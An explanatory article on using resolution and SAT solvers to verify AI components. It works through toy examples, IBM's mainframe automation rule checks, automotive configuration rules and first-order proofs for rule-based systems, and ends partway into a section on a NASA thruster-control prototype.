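# Proving AI components safe with resolution and SAT solvers

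## How a refutation proves a safety property

Boolean satisfiability (SAT) is the problem of finding values for a set of yes/no variables that make a logical formula true, or showing that no such values exist. A SAT solver is a program for this problem. Most solvers in effect use resolution, a rule of inference, to prove that a formula has no solution. Engineers use SAT solvers to check hardware and software designs against requirements. Researchers have applied the same method to components of AI systems, including rule bases, planners, neural networks and the policy rules around language-model agents.

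The method is proof by contradiction. An engineer writes a single formula that combines a description of the component's behavior with the condition that it does the forbidden thing. If the formula has no solution, the component as described cannot do it. Any solution describes a case in which it does. The logic goes back to work on automatic theorem proving around 1960, when Davis and Putnam, in *A Computing Procedure for Quantification Theory*, based their procedure on the observation that refuting not-R is enough to prove a statement R.

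### Clauses, properties and encodings

A literal is a true/false variable or its negation. A clause is an "or" of literals, and a formula in conjunctive normal form (CNF) is an "and" of clauses. An assignment gives each variable the value true or false. It satisfies a clause when it makes at least one of the clause's literals true, and it satisfies the formula when it satisfies every clause. A formula is satisfiable if some assignment satisfies it and unsatisfiable otherwise. Every proof below ends in the empty clause, which no assignment can satisfy because it has no literals.

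A specification is a formal statement of what a component must or must not do. The specifications that matter here are safety properties, which state that a specified bad state or output never occurs. "The motor never runs while there is an obstacle" is a safety property, but "The vehicle eventually arrives" is not, because no single state of the vehicle violates it. The encoding is the translation of the component and the property into the formula that the solver receives. The solver works only on that formula, so a mistake in the encoding carries over into the result.

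### An obstacle, a brake and a motor

For example, a small vehicle controller might have two rules. If there is an obstacle, the brake is on, and if the brake is on, the motor is off. The safety property is that the motor is never on when there is an obstacle. The variables are obstacle, brake and motor. Since "if p then q" means the same as "not-p or q", each rule becomes one clause. The negation of the property is "obstacle and motor", which gives two more clauses of one literal each.

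1. not-obstacle or brake
2. not-brake or not-motor
3. obstacle
4. motor

The resolution rule takes two clauses, one containing a variable x and the other containing not-x, removes x and not-x, and joins what remains. From "C or x" and "D or not-x" it derives "C or D", which logicians call the resolvent. Three applications of the rule are enough here.

5. brake (from 1 and 3)
6. not-motor (from 2 and 5)
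7. the empty clause (from 4 and 6)

No assignment satisfies clause 7, which is empty, so none satisfies clauses 1 to 4 together. A derivation of the empty clause is called a refutation. This one shows that if both rules hold, the motor can't be running when there is an obstacle. It covers all eight combinations of the three variables' values without listing them. Eight would be easy to list, but a component with a hundred variables has 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, which is too many.

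If we drop the second rule, clauses 1, 3 and 4 remain. Resolution derives "brake" and then stops, because no two clauses can be resolved to give a new one. Making obstacle, brake and motor all true satisfies the three clauses. This assignment is a counterexample, meaning a satisfying assignment that describes a violation of the property. In this case, there is an obstacle and the brake is on, but the motor is still pushing against the brake. An engineer can find the missing rule fairly directly from the counterexample, since the remaining rule doesn't connect the brake to the motor.

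The refutation proves the property only for a vehicle that obeys the rules. If a relay sticks and the motor keeps running with the brake on, rule 2 is false of the real machine and the proof no longer applies. A less obvious problem is that the rules may contradict each other. If somebody adds two rules that amount to "brake" and "not-brake", the solver will find a refutation for any property, even one that is plainly false of the vehicle. It is therefore prudent to run the solver on the rules alone first, to check that they have a satisfying assignment.

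### Soundness and completeness

A procedure is sound if it never reports a proof of something false. Resolution is sound. Suppose an assignment satisfies both "C or x" and "D or not-x". If it makes x true, then not-x is false, so some literal of D must be true. If it makes x false, some literal of C must be true. Either way, it satisfies "C or D", the clause that resolution derives from the two. An assignment that satisfies the original clauses therefore satisfies every clause that resolution derives from them. No assignment satisfies the empty clause, so if resolution derives it, no assignment satisfies the original clauses.

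The converse takes more work. A procedure is refutation-complete if it can derive a contradiction from every unsatisfiable set of clauses. Without this, a component might be safe as encoded and still have no resolution proof of it. The proof removes variables one at a time, using a rule from Davis and Putnam's procedure. Pick a variable x. Some clauses contain x; write them "A₁ or x", "A₂ or x" and so on. Some contain not-x; write them "B₁ or not-x", "B₂ or not-x" and so on. The rest do not mention x. Resolve every clause containing x with every clause containing not-x, keep all the resolvents "Aᵢ or Bⱼ" along with the clauses that never mentioned x, and discard everything that did. (Resolvents that contain both a variable and its negation are true whatever happens, and can go as well.)

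The new set has one variable fewer, and it is satisfiable exactly when the old set was. Any assignment that satisfies the old set also satisfies the new one, because resolution is sound. Conversely, any assignment that satisfies the new set can be made to satisfy the old one by choosing a value for x. If the assignment makes every Aᵢ true, setting x to false satisfies all the discarded clauses. If it makes some Aᵢ false, every Bⱼ must be true, because "Aᵢ or Bⱼ" holds for each j, so setting x to true satisfies them. Repeating this until no variables remain leaves either no clauses, which is trivially satisfiable, or the empty clause. An unsatisfiable set stays unsatisfiable after each removal, so it must end in the empty clause, and every new clause along the way came from resolution.

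The procedure takes three steps on the vehicle controller. Removing brake resolves the two rules into "not-obstacle or not-motor", which is the safety property written as a clause. Removing obstacle then leaves the clauses "not-motor" and "motor", and removing motor leaves the empty clause.

In *Propositional Resolution and Prime Implicates Generation*, Peltier (2025) used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to prove that resolution is sound and refutation-complete. Isabelle/HOL is software that checks each step of a formal proof. Peltier's completeness proof constructs a satisfying assignment for any set of clauses that lacks the empty clause and from which resolution can derive nothing new.

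Resolution is refutation-complete, but it cannot derive every consequence of a formula. For example, "a or b" follows from the single clause "a", but resolution cannot derive it, because the rule needs two clauses with opposite literals. If we add the negation of "a or b", which is the pair of clauses "not-a" and "not-b", then "a" resolves with "not-a" to the empty clause. The survey chapter *Proof Complexity and SAT Solving* (Buss and Nordström, 2021) includes a theorem that if a clause follows from a formula, resolution derives either that clause or a shorter one made from some of its literals. In the example, the shorter clause is "a". Peltier's formal development includes a closely related result, that resolution generates every prime implicate of a set of clauses, meaning every strongest clause that follows from it. This limit does not weaken safety proofs, because the engineer adds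 the negated property to the formula and only needs to derive a contradiction.

### From the rule to a solver

Removing variables one at a time works in theory but makes a poor program because the formula can grow too quickly. If twenty clauses contain x and twenty contain not-x, removing x can replace those forty clauses with four hundred, and the next removal starts from the larger set. Davis and Putnam gave a bound of 2(R−1) steps for a formula with R variables, but it doesn't limit the formula's size. In *A Machine Program for Theorem-Proving*, Davis, Logemann and Loveland report that when they programmed the procedure for an IBM 704 with 32,768 words of core memory, the clauses grew too quickly in number and length, and many were duplicates.

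"A Machine Program for Theorem-Proving" (1962) replaced elimination with a splitting rule. The rule sets a variable x to false and tests whether the remaining formula is satisfiable, then does the same with x set to true. The original formula is unsatisfiable exactly when both remaining formulas are. The resulting program took less than two minutes to prove a formula on which an earlier program had run for about 21 minutes without an answer. The search procedure is now called DPLL, after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland, who wrote this paper and the earlier one on elimination.

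A DPLL solver extends a partial assignment step by step. When all but one of a clause's literals are false, the solver makes the remaining literal true. This step is called unit propagation. When no clause forces a value, the solver picks an unassigned variable and tries a value for it, which is called a decision. When a clause is false, the solver returns to an earlier decision and tries the other value, or reports that the formula is unsatisfiable if no untried values remain.

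A failed search of this kind can be read as a resolution proof. Suppose a solver branches on brake first in the four-clause example. (A real one would start with the one-literal clauses 3 and 4 and find the contradiction by propagation alone.) If brake is true, clause 2 forces motor to be false, which makes clause 4 false. Resolving clause 4 with clause 2 gives "not-brake". If brake is false, clause 1 forces obstacle to be false, which makes clause 3 false. Resolving clause 3 with clause 1 gives "brake". Resolving these two results gives the empty clause.

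The same thing happens in larger searches. When both branches on a variable x fail, the branch with x true yields a clause that contains not-x, and the branch with x false yields one that contains x. The other literals of both clauses are false under the earlier decisions. Resolving the two clauses removes x and leaves a clause that is false under the earlier decisions alone. If one of the two clauses does not mention x, it is already false under those decisions and no resolution is needed. At the top of the search there are no earlier decisions, so the clause there is empty. According to Buss and Nordström, the correspondence is exact for plain splitting, and a search with S recursive calls becomes a refutation of at most S clauses in which each clause is used as a premise only once.

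That last restriction can make a proof exponentially longer, because the proof has to derive an intermediate clause again each time it needs it. Conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), the basis of the best current solvers, keeps such clauses. When a clause becomes false, the solver resolves it with the clause that forced one of its literals to be false, then does the same to the result, working backwards through the propagations. In the usual scheme, it stops when the clause contains just one literal assigned by the latest decision or its consequences. It then adds this learned clause to the formula.

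In the example, the solver learns "not-brake" from the first conflict. It undoes the decision, and "not-brake" now holds without any decision. Propagation then reaches a conflict at clause 3, which ends the search. In bigger formulas, the solver can jump back over several decisions to the earliest point where the learned clause forces a value. It also restarts the search from time to time, keeping its learned clauses when it does. Separately, it deletes many learned clauses to save memory and speed up propagation.

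Each learned clause has a short resolution derivation from the clauses before it. A CDCL run that ends in "unsatisfiable" therefore contains a complete resolution refutation whose size is polynomial in the number of learned clauses. Many solvers also simplify the formula with steps that resolution cannot express. The newer certificate formats, in which a solver records its proof for another program to check, allow those steps.

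The theorems so far concern a method, but a solver is a program that may have bugs. Dijkstra and Ahrens (2026), in *Verification of a DPLL Transition System in Rocq*, narrowed the gap between method and program for DPLL. They used the proof assistant Rocq to prove that the procedure always stops and gives the right answer, then extracted a working solver from their Rocq code. The largest example it solved had 155 variables and 1,135 clauses. The solver has no clause learning or restarts and stores its data in plain lists, so it is much simpler than the solvers engineers run on industrial problems.

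SAT was the first problem proved NP-complete, which means that a proposed solution is quick to check and that every other problem with quickly checkable solutions translates into SAT with only polynomial growth. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves every instance in polynomial time, and many theorists believe that the worst case takes roughly 2ⁿ steps for n variables. Yet Buss and Nordström report that solvers routinely handle practical formulas with hundreds of thousands or even millions of variables, while some formulas with a few hundred variables are beyond all of them. They add that there is no good theoretical explanation of why the large formulas are easy. The size of a component is therefore a weak guide to how hard it will be to prove safe, and in practice an engineer has to run the solver to find out.

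Haase points out in *Lecture 5 Resolution* that resolution needs only polynomial time on formulas with at most two literals per clause and on formulas made of Horn clauses, which have at most one literal without a negation. The vehicle controller's formula satisfies both conditions.

### Getting a component into clauses

Most components come as circuits, program code or nested conditions rather than as lists of clauses. The obvious way to convert these to CNF is to multiply them out, but the number of clauses can then grow exponentially. Suppose an alarm condition holds when both sensors in at least one of twenty pairs report a fault, written "(a₁ and b₁) or (a₂ and b₂) or ... or (a₂₀ and b₂₀)". Multiplying this out gives one clause for each way of choosing one sensor from every pair, which makes 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, clauses.

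Grigori Tseitin's solution, from the 1960s, is to give each intermediate result its own variable. Each pair gets a variable t that stands for "a and b", defined by three clauses: "not-t or a", "not-t or b", and "t or not-a or not-b". One more clause, "t₁ or t₂ or ... or t₂₀", expresses the condition. The total is 61 clauses instead of a million. For a circuit, every gate gets its own variable and a few clauses, so the formula grows in proportion to the size of the circuit.

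The new formula has more variables, so it is not strictly equivalent to the old one. But the inputs determine the value of every auxiliary variable, which means the solutions of the two formulas match one to one, and an engineer who gets a counterexample can ignore the t's.

Rules that involve numbers need more than a SAT solver. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver combines a SAT solver with procedures for theories such as linear arithmetic. Suppose the controller's rules mention "distance below 10 metres" and "distance above 20 metres". The SAT solver treats each as a yes/no variable, so it may propose an assignment in which both are true. The arithmetic procedure finds that no distance satisfies both and returns the clause "not the first or not the second", which rules out that combination for the rest of the search. This repeats until the arithmetic procedure accepts an assignment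 or the clauses become unsatisfiable. Most work on proving neural networks safe over real-valued inputs needs this kind of arithmetic.

### Finite clausal form

Whether resolution alone can settle questions about a component depends on whether the component has a finite clausal form. This is a finite CNF formula whose solutions, ignoring auxiliary variables, correspond exactly to the component's possible input-output pairs or transitions.

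Every function from n bits to m bits can be written as a set of clauses. For each of the 2ⁿ inputs u and each output bit, the set contains one clause of n+1 literals. Each of the first n literals is true when the corresponding input bit differs from that of u, and the last is true when the output bit has the value that the function gives it on u. If the input is u, the first n literals are false, so the last must be true, which fixes the output bit. For any other input, the clause is already satisfied. The whole formula has m·2ⁿ clauses. With one output bit, that is 1,024 clauses for ten input bits and more than 10¹⁹ for 64, which is too many for any computer to store. Tseitin's encoding usually gives a much shorter formula for a component that exists as a circuit or a program of moderate size. Not every function has a short formula, however, because there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ functions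 from n bits to one bit, far more than there are short formulas.

For a component with memory, the formula describes transitions instead of input-output pairs, with one set of variables for the present state and another for the next. A proof by induction that the component never reaches a bad state takes two refutations. The first shows that no starting state is bad, and the second shows that no step leads from a good state to a bad one. Another method chains k copies of the transition formula and refutes the claim that something bad happens along the chain. This proves only a bounded guarantee, that nothing bad happens within k steps.

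A CNF formula with k variables has at most 2ᵏ solutions, but a function on even a short interval of real numbers has infinitely many input-output pairs, so no finite formula's solutions can match those pairs one to one. One of two ways round this is to make the domain finite. A 32-bit floating-point number is a string of 32 bits, so a program that computes with such numbers has a finite clausal form, though possibly an enormous one, even when the real-valued function it approximates has none. A proof about either the program or the function does not automatically apply to the other, because rounding can make their outputs differ.

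The second way is exact abstraction, which works when the component's behaviour depends only on the answers to finitely many yes/no questions about its real-valued input. A thermostat that heats below 19 degrees and sounds an alarm above 30 needs only two variables, "below 19" and "above 30", and one clause to rule out both being true. If an abstraction allows more behaviour than the component has, a refutation still proves the component safe, because it covers everything the component does. A satisfying assignment is then weaker evidence of a fault, because it may describe something the component never does.

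## IBM's mainframe automation rules checked by SAT

Large companies use IBM's System Automation software to run applications on clusters of mainframe computers. The software starts applications in the right order, monitors them and restarts them after a failure, on another machine if necessary. An airline's reservation system, for example, may need its database running before its transaction manager can start, and the database may need other programs in turn. A customer can have several thousand applications with about as many dependencies, too many for operators to control by hand. The product is now called IBM Z System Automation, and IBM (2025) documents version 4.4.

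The version on sale around 2001 made its decisions with an expert system, a program that applies rules supplied by human specialists. This one had a few hundred rules. Each rule has a when-part, a condition on variables with finitely many values, and a then-part, which sets one variable to one value. For example, one rule sets a resource's overall status to Satisfactory when its desired and observed statuses are both Available and a few other conditions hold. Whenever a variable changes, the program tests the rules again and applies one whose condition holds, repeating this until no rule changes anything.

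If two rules keep undoing each other, the program never reaches that point, and it may then make wrong decisions or stop controlling the whole cluster. Sinz, Küchlin and Lumpp (2001) tried to prove that this cannot happen in *Towards a Verification of the Rule-Based Expert System of the IBM SA*. Sinz and Küchlin worked at the University of Tübingen and Lumpp at IBM. Jürgen Schneider of IBM joined them as fourth author of a longer journal paper, *Detection of dynamic execution errors in IBM system automation's rule-based expert system* (Sinz, Lumpp and colleagues, 2002). The team worked on a release that was close to shipment and had already had months of professional testing.

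### From rules to a loop formula

The translation turns a status variable with seven possible values into seven yes/no variables, one for each value. One clause requires at least one of them to be true, and 21 two-literal clauses, one for each pair, prevent any two from being true together. The rules use only variables with finitely many values, so a single step of the expert system has a finite clausal form.

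Next, each rule becomes a small program in propositional dynamic logic (PDL), a logic for reasoning about what programs can do. The rule "when F, set v to b" becomes a guarded assignment, which tests that F holds and that v is not already b, then sets v to b. The second condition excludes trivial loops in which a rule fires repeatedly without changing anything. IBM's software only partly fixes the order of the rules, so one step of the expert system is a free choice among all these guarded assignments. The desired property is that this step cannot repeat forever. Ordinary PDL can't express this, so the researchers used an extension with an operator for endless repetition.

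A prover for propositional dynamic logic (PDL) could in principle check the rules for loops, but Sinz and colleagues expected the problem to reach or exceed the limits of such provers. They used PDL to model the rules correctly, then translated the question about loops into propositional logic so that SAT solvers could answer it.

There are finitely many states, so an endless run must eventually return to a state it has already been in. Proving termination therefore means proving that there is no loop of any length. The shortest possible loop has two steps and changes one variable v from a value a to a value b and back. Write F(a) for the condition of the rule that sets v to a, and F(b) for the condition of the rule that sets it to b. (If several rules set v to the same value, we can join their conditions with "or".)

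Suppose v starts at a. The loop occurs if F(b) holds in the starting state and F(a) holds in the state after v has become b. A rule changes only one variable, so these two states differ only in the value of v. To find out whether F(a) holds in the second state, we can therefore take F(a), replace "v = b" with true and "v = c" with false for every other value c, and evaluate the result in the starting state. Call this modified condition F(a)[v:=b]. A two-step loop between a and b exists exactly when some assignment satisfies

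(v = a) and F(b) and F(a)[v:=b]

along with the clauses that give each variable exactly one value. If the solver refutes this formula for every variable and every pair of its values, the rules have no two-step loop. The substitution also saves space, because the formula needs only one copy of the variables even though it describes two states.

### Two overlapping rules

The project's slides, *Verification of the IBM System Automation's Expert System* (Sinz, Küchlin and Lumpp, 2001), include a toy example with two rules for one application.

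1. When the state is down, the goal is up and the dependencies are fulfilled, set the state to up.
2. When the state is up and there is an I/O error, set the state to down.

Together, the two rules can cause an endless loop, although each seems sensible by itself. To check this, let v be the state, a be "down" and b be "up". F(up) is "down and goal-up and fulfilled", and F(down) is "up and error". Substituting "up" for the state turns F(down) into "error", so the loop formula is "down and goal-up and fulfilled and error". Setting all four to true satisfies it. In that situation the software starts the application, stops it because of the error, and repeats the cycle.

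A third rule in the slides sets the dependencies to "pending" when there is an I/O error. Its effect depends on when it runs. If the software always settles the dependencies before it computes the state, every state in which the loop could start must satisfy the clause "not-error or pending". Resolving this clause with "error" gives "pending". The dependencies can't be both pending and fulfilled, so another resolution gives "not-fulfilled". This contradicts "fulfilled", so the loop can't start.

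IBM's software computes some variables before others, so the researchers added clauses to their formulas assuming that certain variables had already settled. The 2001 paper assumed this for all variables other than v, while the journal paper by Sinz and colleagues assumed it only for variables with a higher priority than v. The newer assumption excludes fewer states, so a refutation under it covers more of them.

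### Seven alarms and three faults

The experiment covered the 41 rules that compute a resource's compound status, a variable that summarises the condition of the resource. It has seven values, among them Satisfactory, Degraded and Problem. Seven values make 21 pairs, so there were 21 formulas to refute. Each had 72 yes/no variables, according to the journal paper, of which 39 described values that the rules compute and 33 described inputs from outside. (The slides give 74 variables in all.)

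The researchers used a DPLL prover from their own group. It accepted formulas that were not in CNF and treated "exactly one of these variables is true" as a single construct, which kept the formulas to about 1,500 symbols. It decided each of the 21 formulas in under a second.

Fourteen of the formulas were unsatisfiable. The other seven had satisfying assignments, each describing a possible endless loop. Experts at IBM examined these loops and found that most could not occur in practice, because they involved combinations of inputs that the rest of the system never produces. The rules did not include these restrictions, so the researchers added them to the formulas, and three loops remained.

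A list of satisfying assignments is not much help to someone repairing a rule. For the loop between Degraded and Problem, the prover listed 301 assignments, most of which differed only in variables unrelated to the fault. Sinz and colleagues therefore also built a binary decision diagram for each faulty formula, which is a graph that represents all the satisfying assignments at once. They used it to remove every variable that did not occur in the two rules concerned, which reduced the 301 assignments to one case. In that case, the resource could be started, its desired status was Available, its observed status was Degraded, an external stop had failed, and two other conditions held. IBM's experts repaired the loop by changing one of the two rules. The other two loops were reduced to three cases each.

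IBM reproduced all three loops by emulation on a mainframe test system and changed the product before it shipped. The researchers report that their final check found no two-step loops. Testing and code reviews had missed the faults, although the researchers concede in the journal paper that the faults were arguably unlikely to appear in use.

Nearly all the effort was human, and the solver's running time hardly mattered. The researchers describe the modelling as substantial but manageable work, and IBM's specialists had to examine the counterexamples. Neither paper reports a certificate for the unsatisfiable formulas, so a reader has to trust the Tübingen prover as well as the translation.

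### When an added assumption is wrong

The false alarms came from missing information about the environment. The solver treats every combination of inputs as possible unless a clause excludes it, so it can report loops that start from situations that never arise. To prevent this, the researchers added clauses, including one that links whether a resource can be started to whether the monitoring system observes it to be starting.

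A wrong clause causes the opposite mistake. In the toy example, suppose somebody believes that operators always withdraw the goal "up" during an I/O error, and adds the clause "not-goal-up or not-error". Resolving it with "goal-up" gives "not-error", which contradicts "error". The two original rules now pass the check without the third. But if an operator leaves the goal in place during an error, the application will still start and stop forever.

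I think this second error is the more dangerous one, though neither would be hard to fix once somebody noticed it.

A wrong assumption is riskier than a missing one because it can produce a false proof of safety, which people rarely recheck, whereas a missing assumption produces an alarm that somebody investigates. The risk was greater at IBM because experts supplied the restrictions after seeing the counterexamples, and someone looking for a reason to dismiss an alarm may accept a restriction that is only usually true.

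Emulation confirmed the three remaining loops, while the experts dismissed the other four on their own judgement. An operator could test such judgements by searching the logs of running systems for the excluded combinations. Repeating the search after changes to the monitoring software would also make sense, since an assumption about inputs can become false even when the rules stay the same.

### Loops outside the proof

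The 21 checks covered two-step loops in one variable. Longer loops can exist even without two-step loops. Suppose the following four rules control two applications, A and B.

1. When B is down, start A.
2. When A is up, start B.
3. When B is up, stop A.
4. When A is down, stop B.

Starting A and stopping A require opposite states of B, so no two-step loop can change A back and forth while B stays the same. Likewise, no two-step loop can change B back and forth while A stays the same. These rules would therefore pass the two-step check for both variables. Yet if both applications are down, the rules can start A, start B, stop A and stop B, which returns the system to its initial state.

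The 2001 paper did not cover loops through several variables, but Sinz and colleagues extended the theory to them in the journal paper. A sequence of assignments can return to its starting state only if every variable it changes also changes back. They defined a formula for each sequence that meets this condition, using the same substitution as before but carrying forward all earlier assignments. They then proved that the rules have no loop of length n exactly when all the formulas for sequences of length n are unsatisfiable.

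This reduces termination to a finite but possibly enormous number of SAT problems. The only general limit on a loop's length is the number of states the computed variables can be in. Ten variables with seven values each have about 282 million states, and the rules for a counter that runs through every state before repeating have no shorter loop. Even loops of ten steps allow up to 70¹⁰ (about 2.8 × 10¹⁸) sequences of assignments, before discarding those that can't close. A particular rule base may have a much lower limit on loop length, but the researchers ran only the two-step check.

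The proofs also hold the external inputs fixed while the rules run. If an application's observed status flickers between two values, its compound status may flicker too, and the proofs do not rule this out. Sinz and colleagues note that sensible results require short computations and inputs that do not change often.

The check also did not cover all of the rules' behavior. It assumed that variables with a higher priority than the compound status would settle, but its 21 formulas did not test those variables for loops. If two rules tried to give such a variable different values in the same state, the added clauses would contradict each other, and the formula would exclude that state instead of revealing the problem. The researchers also wrote down the property that the rules always reach the same result regardless of their order, but did not prove it. They left checking customer-defined dependencies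 for future work.

### Anomaly checkers and Event-B

Developers had been checking expert systems automatically since the early 1980s, mostly by looking for suspicious patterns in the rules. *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems* (Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh, 1992) sorted these patterns into four types of anomaly.

- Redundancy: removing a rule would never change the final conclusions. "Tenured professors are faculty" is redundant if another rule makes all professors faculty.
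- Ambivalence: permissible inputs lead to conclusions that cannot hold together, such as that one student is both an undergraduate and a graduate student.
- Circularity: a chain of rules leads back to its own starting condition.
- Deficiency: some permissible input leads to no final conclusion. If there are rules for small and large items only, a medium item gets no price.

The early tools mostly compared rules in pairs. Stanford University's 1982 Rule Checker Program could find a rule that duplicated another, but not one that repeated the combined effect of two others. KB-Reducer, from AT&T Bell Laboratories, followed whole chains of rules by working out which sets of inputs led to each conclusion. It could not do this for rule bases with circular chains, so it reported the circularity and left redundancy and ambivalence unchecked.

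The toy rules for starting and stopping an application show what a SAT check adds. CHECK, a tool from Lockheed, records which rules' conclusions appear in other rules' conditions and searches the resulting graph for cycles. The two toy rules form a cycle. Adding the condition that there is no I/O error to the first rule would prevent the two-step loop but leave the cycle in the graph, so a search that ignores the other conditions cannot distinguish the faulty pair from the repaired one. A SAT check can, because the loop formula for the repaired pair requires both "error" and "not-error" and is therefore unsatisfiable.

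Rules also work differently in different systems. In many older expert systems, rules only add conclusions and never withdraw them. The rules "anyone with a degree is a graduate" and "any graduate has a degree" are circular, but may be harmless in such a system because the program can detect the repetition and stop. IBM's rules overwrite values, so a cycle can keep the system changing forever. Preece and colleagues therefore treat anomalies as symptoms of probable errors, which a designer has to examine. Their method also relies on experts to list impossible combinations of facts, and they expect some of these to be discovered only during checking, as happened at IBM.

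More recent work has used stronger logics. The tool vIRONy, described in *Analysis and verification of ECA rules in intelligent environments* (2018), translates questions about rules for smart environments into problems for SMT solvers and for programs that analyse termination. Event-B is a method for modelling systems as states and events in set theory and first-order logic. *Using the Event-B Formal Method and the Rodin Framework* applied it to an expert system's knowledge base, and a recent preprint, *Formal specification and verification of rule-based artificial intelligence systems using Event-B*, applies it to rule-based AI more generally.

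In the preprint's approach, the engineer models the activation and execution of rules as events and writes the required properties as invariants and theorems. These properties include freedom from conflicts, redundancy and livelock, in which a system keeps acting without making progress. The Rodin software platform generates the statements to be proved and proves them automatically. The case study is SmartAir, an AI-driven fan controller. A proof of this general kind can cover runs of any length, for instance by finding a quantity that every step lowers, whereas the IBM check stopped at two steps. But an engineer still has to supply the model and its assumptions about the environment, so a wrong assumption can hide a fault here too.

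### Ten thousand rules for Mercedes cars

Forty-one rules are a small test for a SAT solver, but the Tübingen group also checked the rules that DaimlerChrysler used to decide which combinations of options its Mercedes factories could build. *Formal Verification in an Industrial Context* (Sinz, 2002) reports up to 1,500 yes/no variables and 10,000 rules. One sample rule in Sinz's slides requires every police car to have a high-capacity battery and no model badge on the boot. Solvers of the time decided every formula of this size in under a second.

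To check whether customers could order an option, the group asked the solver for a valid order that included it. If there was none, the formula was unsatisfiable and the option was useless, which often revealed a fault. The group's tool then looked for a small set of rules that was enough to cause the contradiction. *Formal methods for the validation of automotive product configuration data* (Sinz, Kaiser and Küchlin, 2003) describes a case in which three of the 821 rules for a C-class limousine excluded an option. In another case, the tool narrowed 1,142 rules to four.

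Sinz suggests this is why the checks were so fast. If a handful of rules always causes the contradiction, there is a short resolution proof, and the solver may find it quickly. He presents this as a hypothesis with some support from early experiments.

The checks found real errors, including one option that could not physically be built because of a design oversight. However, the link between the model and the working software was weaker than in the IBM case. DaimlerChrysler's program was written in COBOL, and the researchers found no document defining what its rules meant. The company's specialists explained the rules to them in long conversations. Sinz and colleagues therefore caution that their proofs concern a logical model, and that the COBOL program may differ from it in details.

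## Resolution proofs for rules with variables

The rules at IBM and DaimlerChrysler referred to a fixed list of variables, each with finitely many values. Many expert systems have more general rules. For example, "If a pump is leaking, stop it" applies to every pump in a plant, including any installed later. Propositional resolution can't handle this rule directly, because it can't refer to "any pump".

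First-order logic has variables such as x that stand for objects, constants such as a that name particular objects, and predicates such as leaking(x), which is true of some objects and false of others. It also has function symbols, which build names out of other names. If f means "the backup of", then f(a) is the backup of a, and f(f(a)) is the backup of that backup. A clause with variables is true when it holds for every choice of objects.

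### Unification and Herbrand's theorem

Resolution can derive "stopping(pump7)" from the clauses "leaking(pump7)" and "not-leaking(x) or stopping(x)" once we substitute pump7 for x, which makes the two leaking literals exact opposites. Unification finds such substitutions. It compares two expressions part by part and substitutes for a variable wherever they differ. It fails if it finds two different constants or function symbols in the same place, or if it would have to replace x with a longer expression that contains x.

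Unification makes only the substitutions needed for a match. To match "feeds(x, y)" with "feeds(pump7, z)", it replaces x with pump7 and y with z. Since z remains a variable, the resulting clause still applies to every z. First-order resolution also needs factoring, which merges two literals of one clause when a substitution makes them identical.

Replacing every variable in a clause with a name that has no variables gives an instance of the clause. Jacques Herbrand proved in 1930 that a set of clauses is unsatisfiable exactly when some finite set of its instances is unsatisfiable in propositional logic, where each expression such as leaking(pump7) counts as a single yes/no variable. Davis and Putnam's 1960 procedure used Herbrand's theorem directly, generating more and more instances and testing them for a contradiction. Resolution with unification, which J. A. Robinson published in 1965,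 avoids much of this work because one step on clauses with variables can replace a separate step for every instance.

### Rule systems as axioms

Waldinger and Stickel (1992), in *Proving Properties Of Rule-Based Systems*, used first-order proofs to look for flaws in rule-based systems. Their method encodes a system as axioms, which are formulas that a proof can assume. Some axioms express the rules themselves, some describe how the rule language runs them, and some state facts about the subject domain, such as that no valve is both open and closed. Each validation task is then to prove a conjecture from the axioms, for example that the rules always terminate, that they can't reach a certain state, or that they are consistent.

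The axioms about the rule language matter most when rules delete facts. In ordinary logic, a fact that follows from the axioms stays true, but a rule can make "pump7 is stopped" false by starting the pump. Rushby and Crow (1990), in *Evaluation of an Expert System for Fault Detection, Isolation, and Recovery*, drew on Stickel and Waldinger's work to define what such a rule does. The program's working memory is a set of facts without variables. A rule can fire if, under some substitution, all of its positive conditions are in the memory and none of its negated conditions are. Firing removes some facts and adds others. As before, a proof by induction has to show that the safety property holds at the start and that no rule can make it false.

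For example, suppose a rule starts a pump by removing the fact that it is stopped and adding the fact that it is running. The safety property is that no pump is ever both stopped and running. Let c be the pump the rule starts, and let running′ and stopped′ describe a pump's state after the rule fires. We assume the property holds before the rule fires (clause 1), describe the rule's effect (clauses 2 to 4), and suppose that some pump d violates the property afterwards (clauses 5 and 6).

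1. not-running(x) or not-stopped(x)
2. not-running′(x) or running(x) or x = c
3. not-stopped′(x) or stopped(x)
4. not-stopped′(x) or x ≠ c
5. running′(d)
6. stopped′(d)

Resolution with unification then finds a contradiction.

7. running(d) or d = c (from 2 and 5)
8. d ≠ c (from 4 and 6)
9. running(d) (from 7 and 8)
10. not-stopped(d) (from 1 and 9)
11. stopped(d) (from 3 and 6)
12. the empty clause (from 10 and 11)

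This refutation substitutes only d for x. Clauses 1 to 4 with that substitution, together with clauses 5 and 6, therefore form a finite unsatisfiable set of the kind Herbrand's theorem guarantees, and a SAT solver could refute them. Since c and d can be any pumps, the proof covers a plant with any number of pumps. If the programmer forgot to make the rule remove "stopped", clause 4 would disappear and the remaining clauses would be satisfiable with d = c. In that counterexample, the pump that has just started is still marked as stopped.

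Waldinger and Stickel used the theorem prover SNARK (SRI's New Automated Reasoning Kit). *SNARK Theorem Prover* lists resolution, paramodulation (a rule for replacing equals with equals) and mathematical induction among the prover's features. Induction extends a proof about one step to runs of any length. It can also prove termination, if the engineer finds a measure of the working memory that shrinks at every step and can't shrink forever.

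*Proving properties of rule-based systems* (Waldinger and Stickel, 1991), an earlier conference paper, reports that SNARK had established properties of "a number of simple rule-based systems." This is weaker evidence of practical use than the IBM case, but the method was more general. It covers rules that delete facts, and the paper also treats detecting anomalies and generating test cases as conjectures. SNARK was later used for larger jobs. *A Guide to SNARK* (Stickel, Waldinger and Chaudhri, 2000) reports that it became the deductive core of NASA's Amphion system, which assembles software from components.

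Engineers often have no full specification for a rule-based system. In their 1992 study, Waldinger and Stickel also found that trying to prove a series of conjectures let them develop one gradually. They suggested that this specification could then be the basis for rebuilding the system with conventional software.

### When the order of the rules matters

Rushby and Crow, also at SRI, tried to verify a prototype from NASA. It concerned the Manned Maneuvering Unit, a backpack with 24 gas thrusters that let an astronaut fly outside a spacecraft. The prototype had 104 rules, written in a language called CLIPS, that were meant to detect a fault in a simplified model of the backpack's control electronics and switch to a backup. Seventy-three of the rules did little more than list the correct thruster signals for each command.

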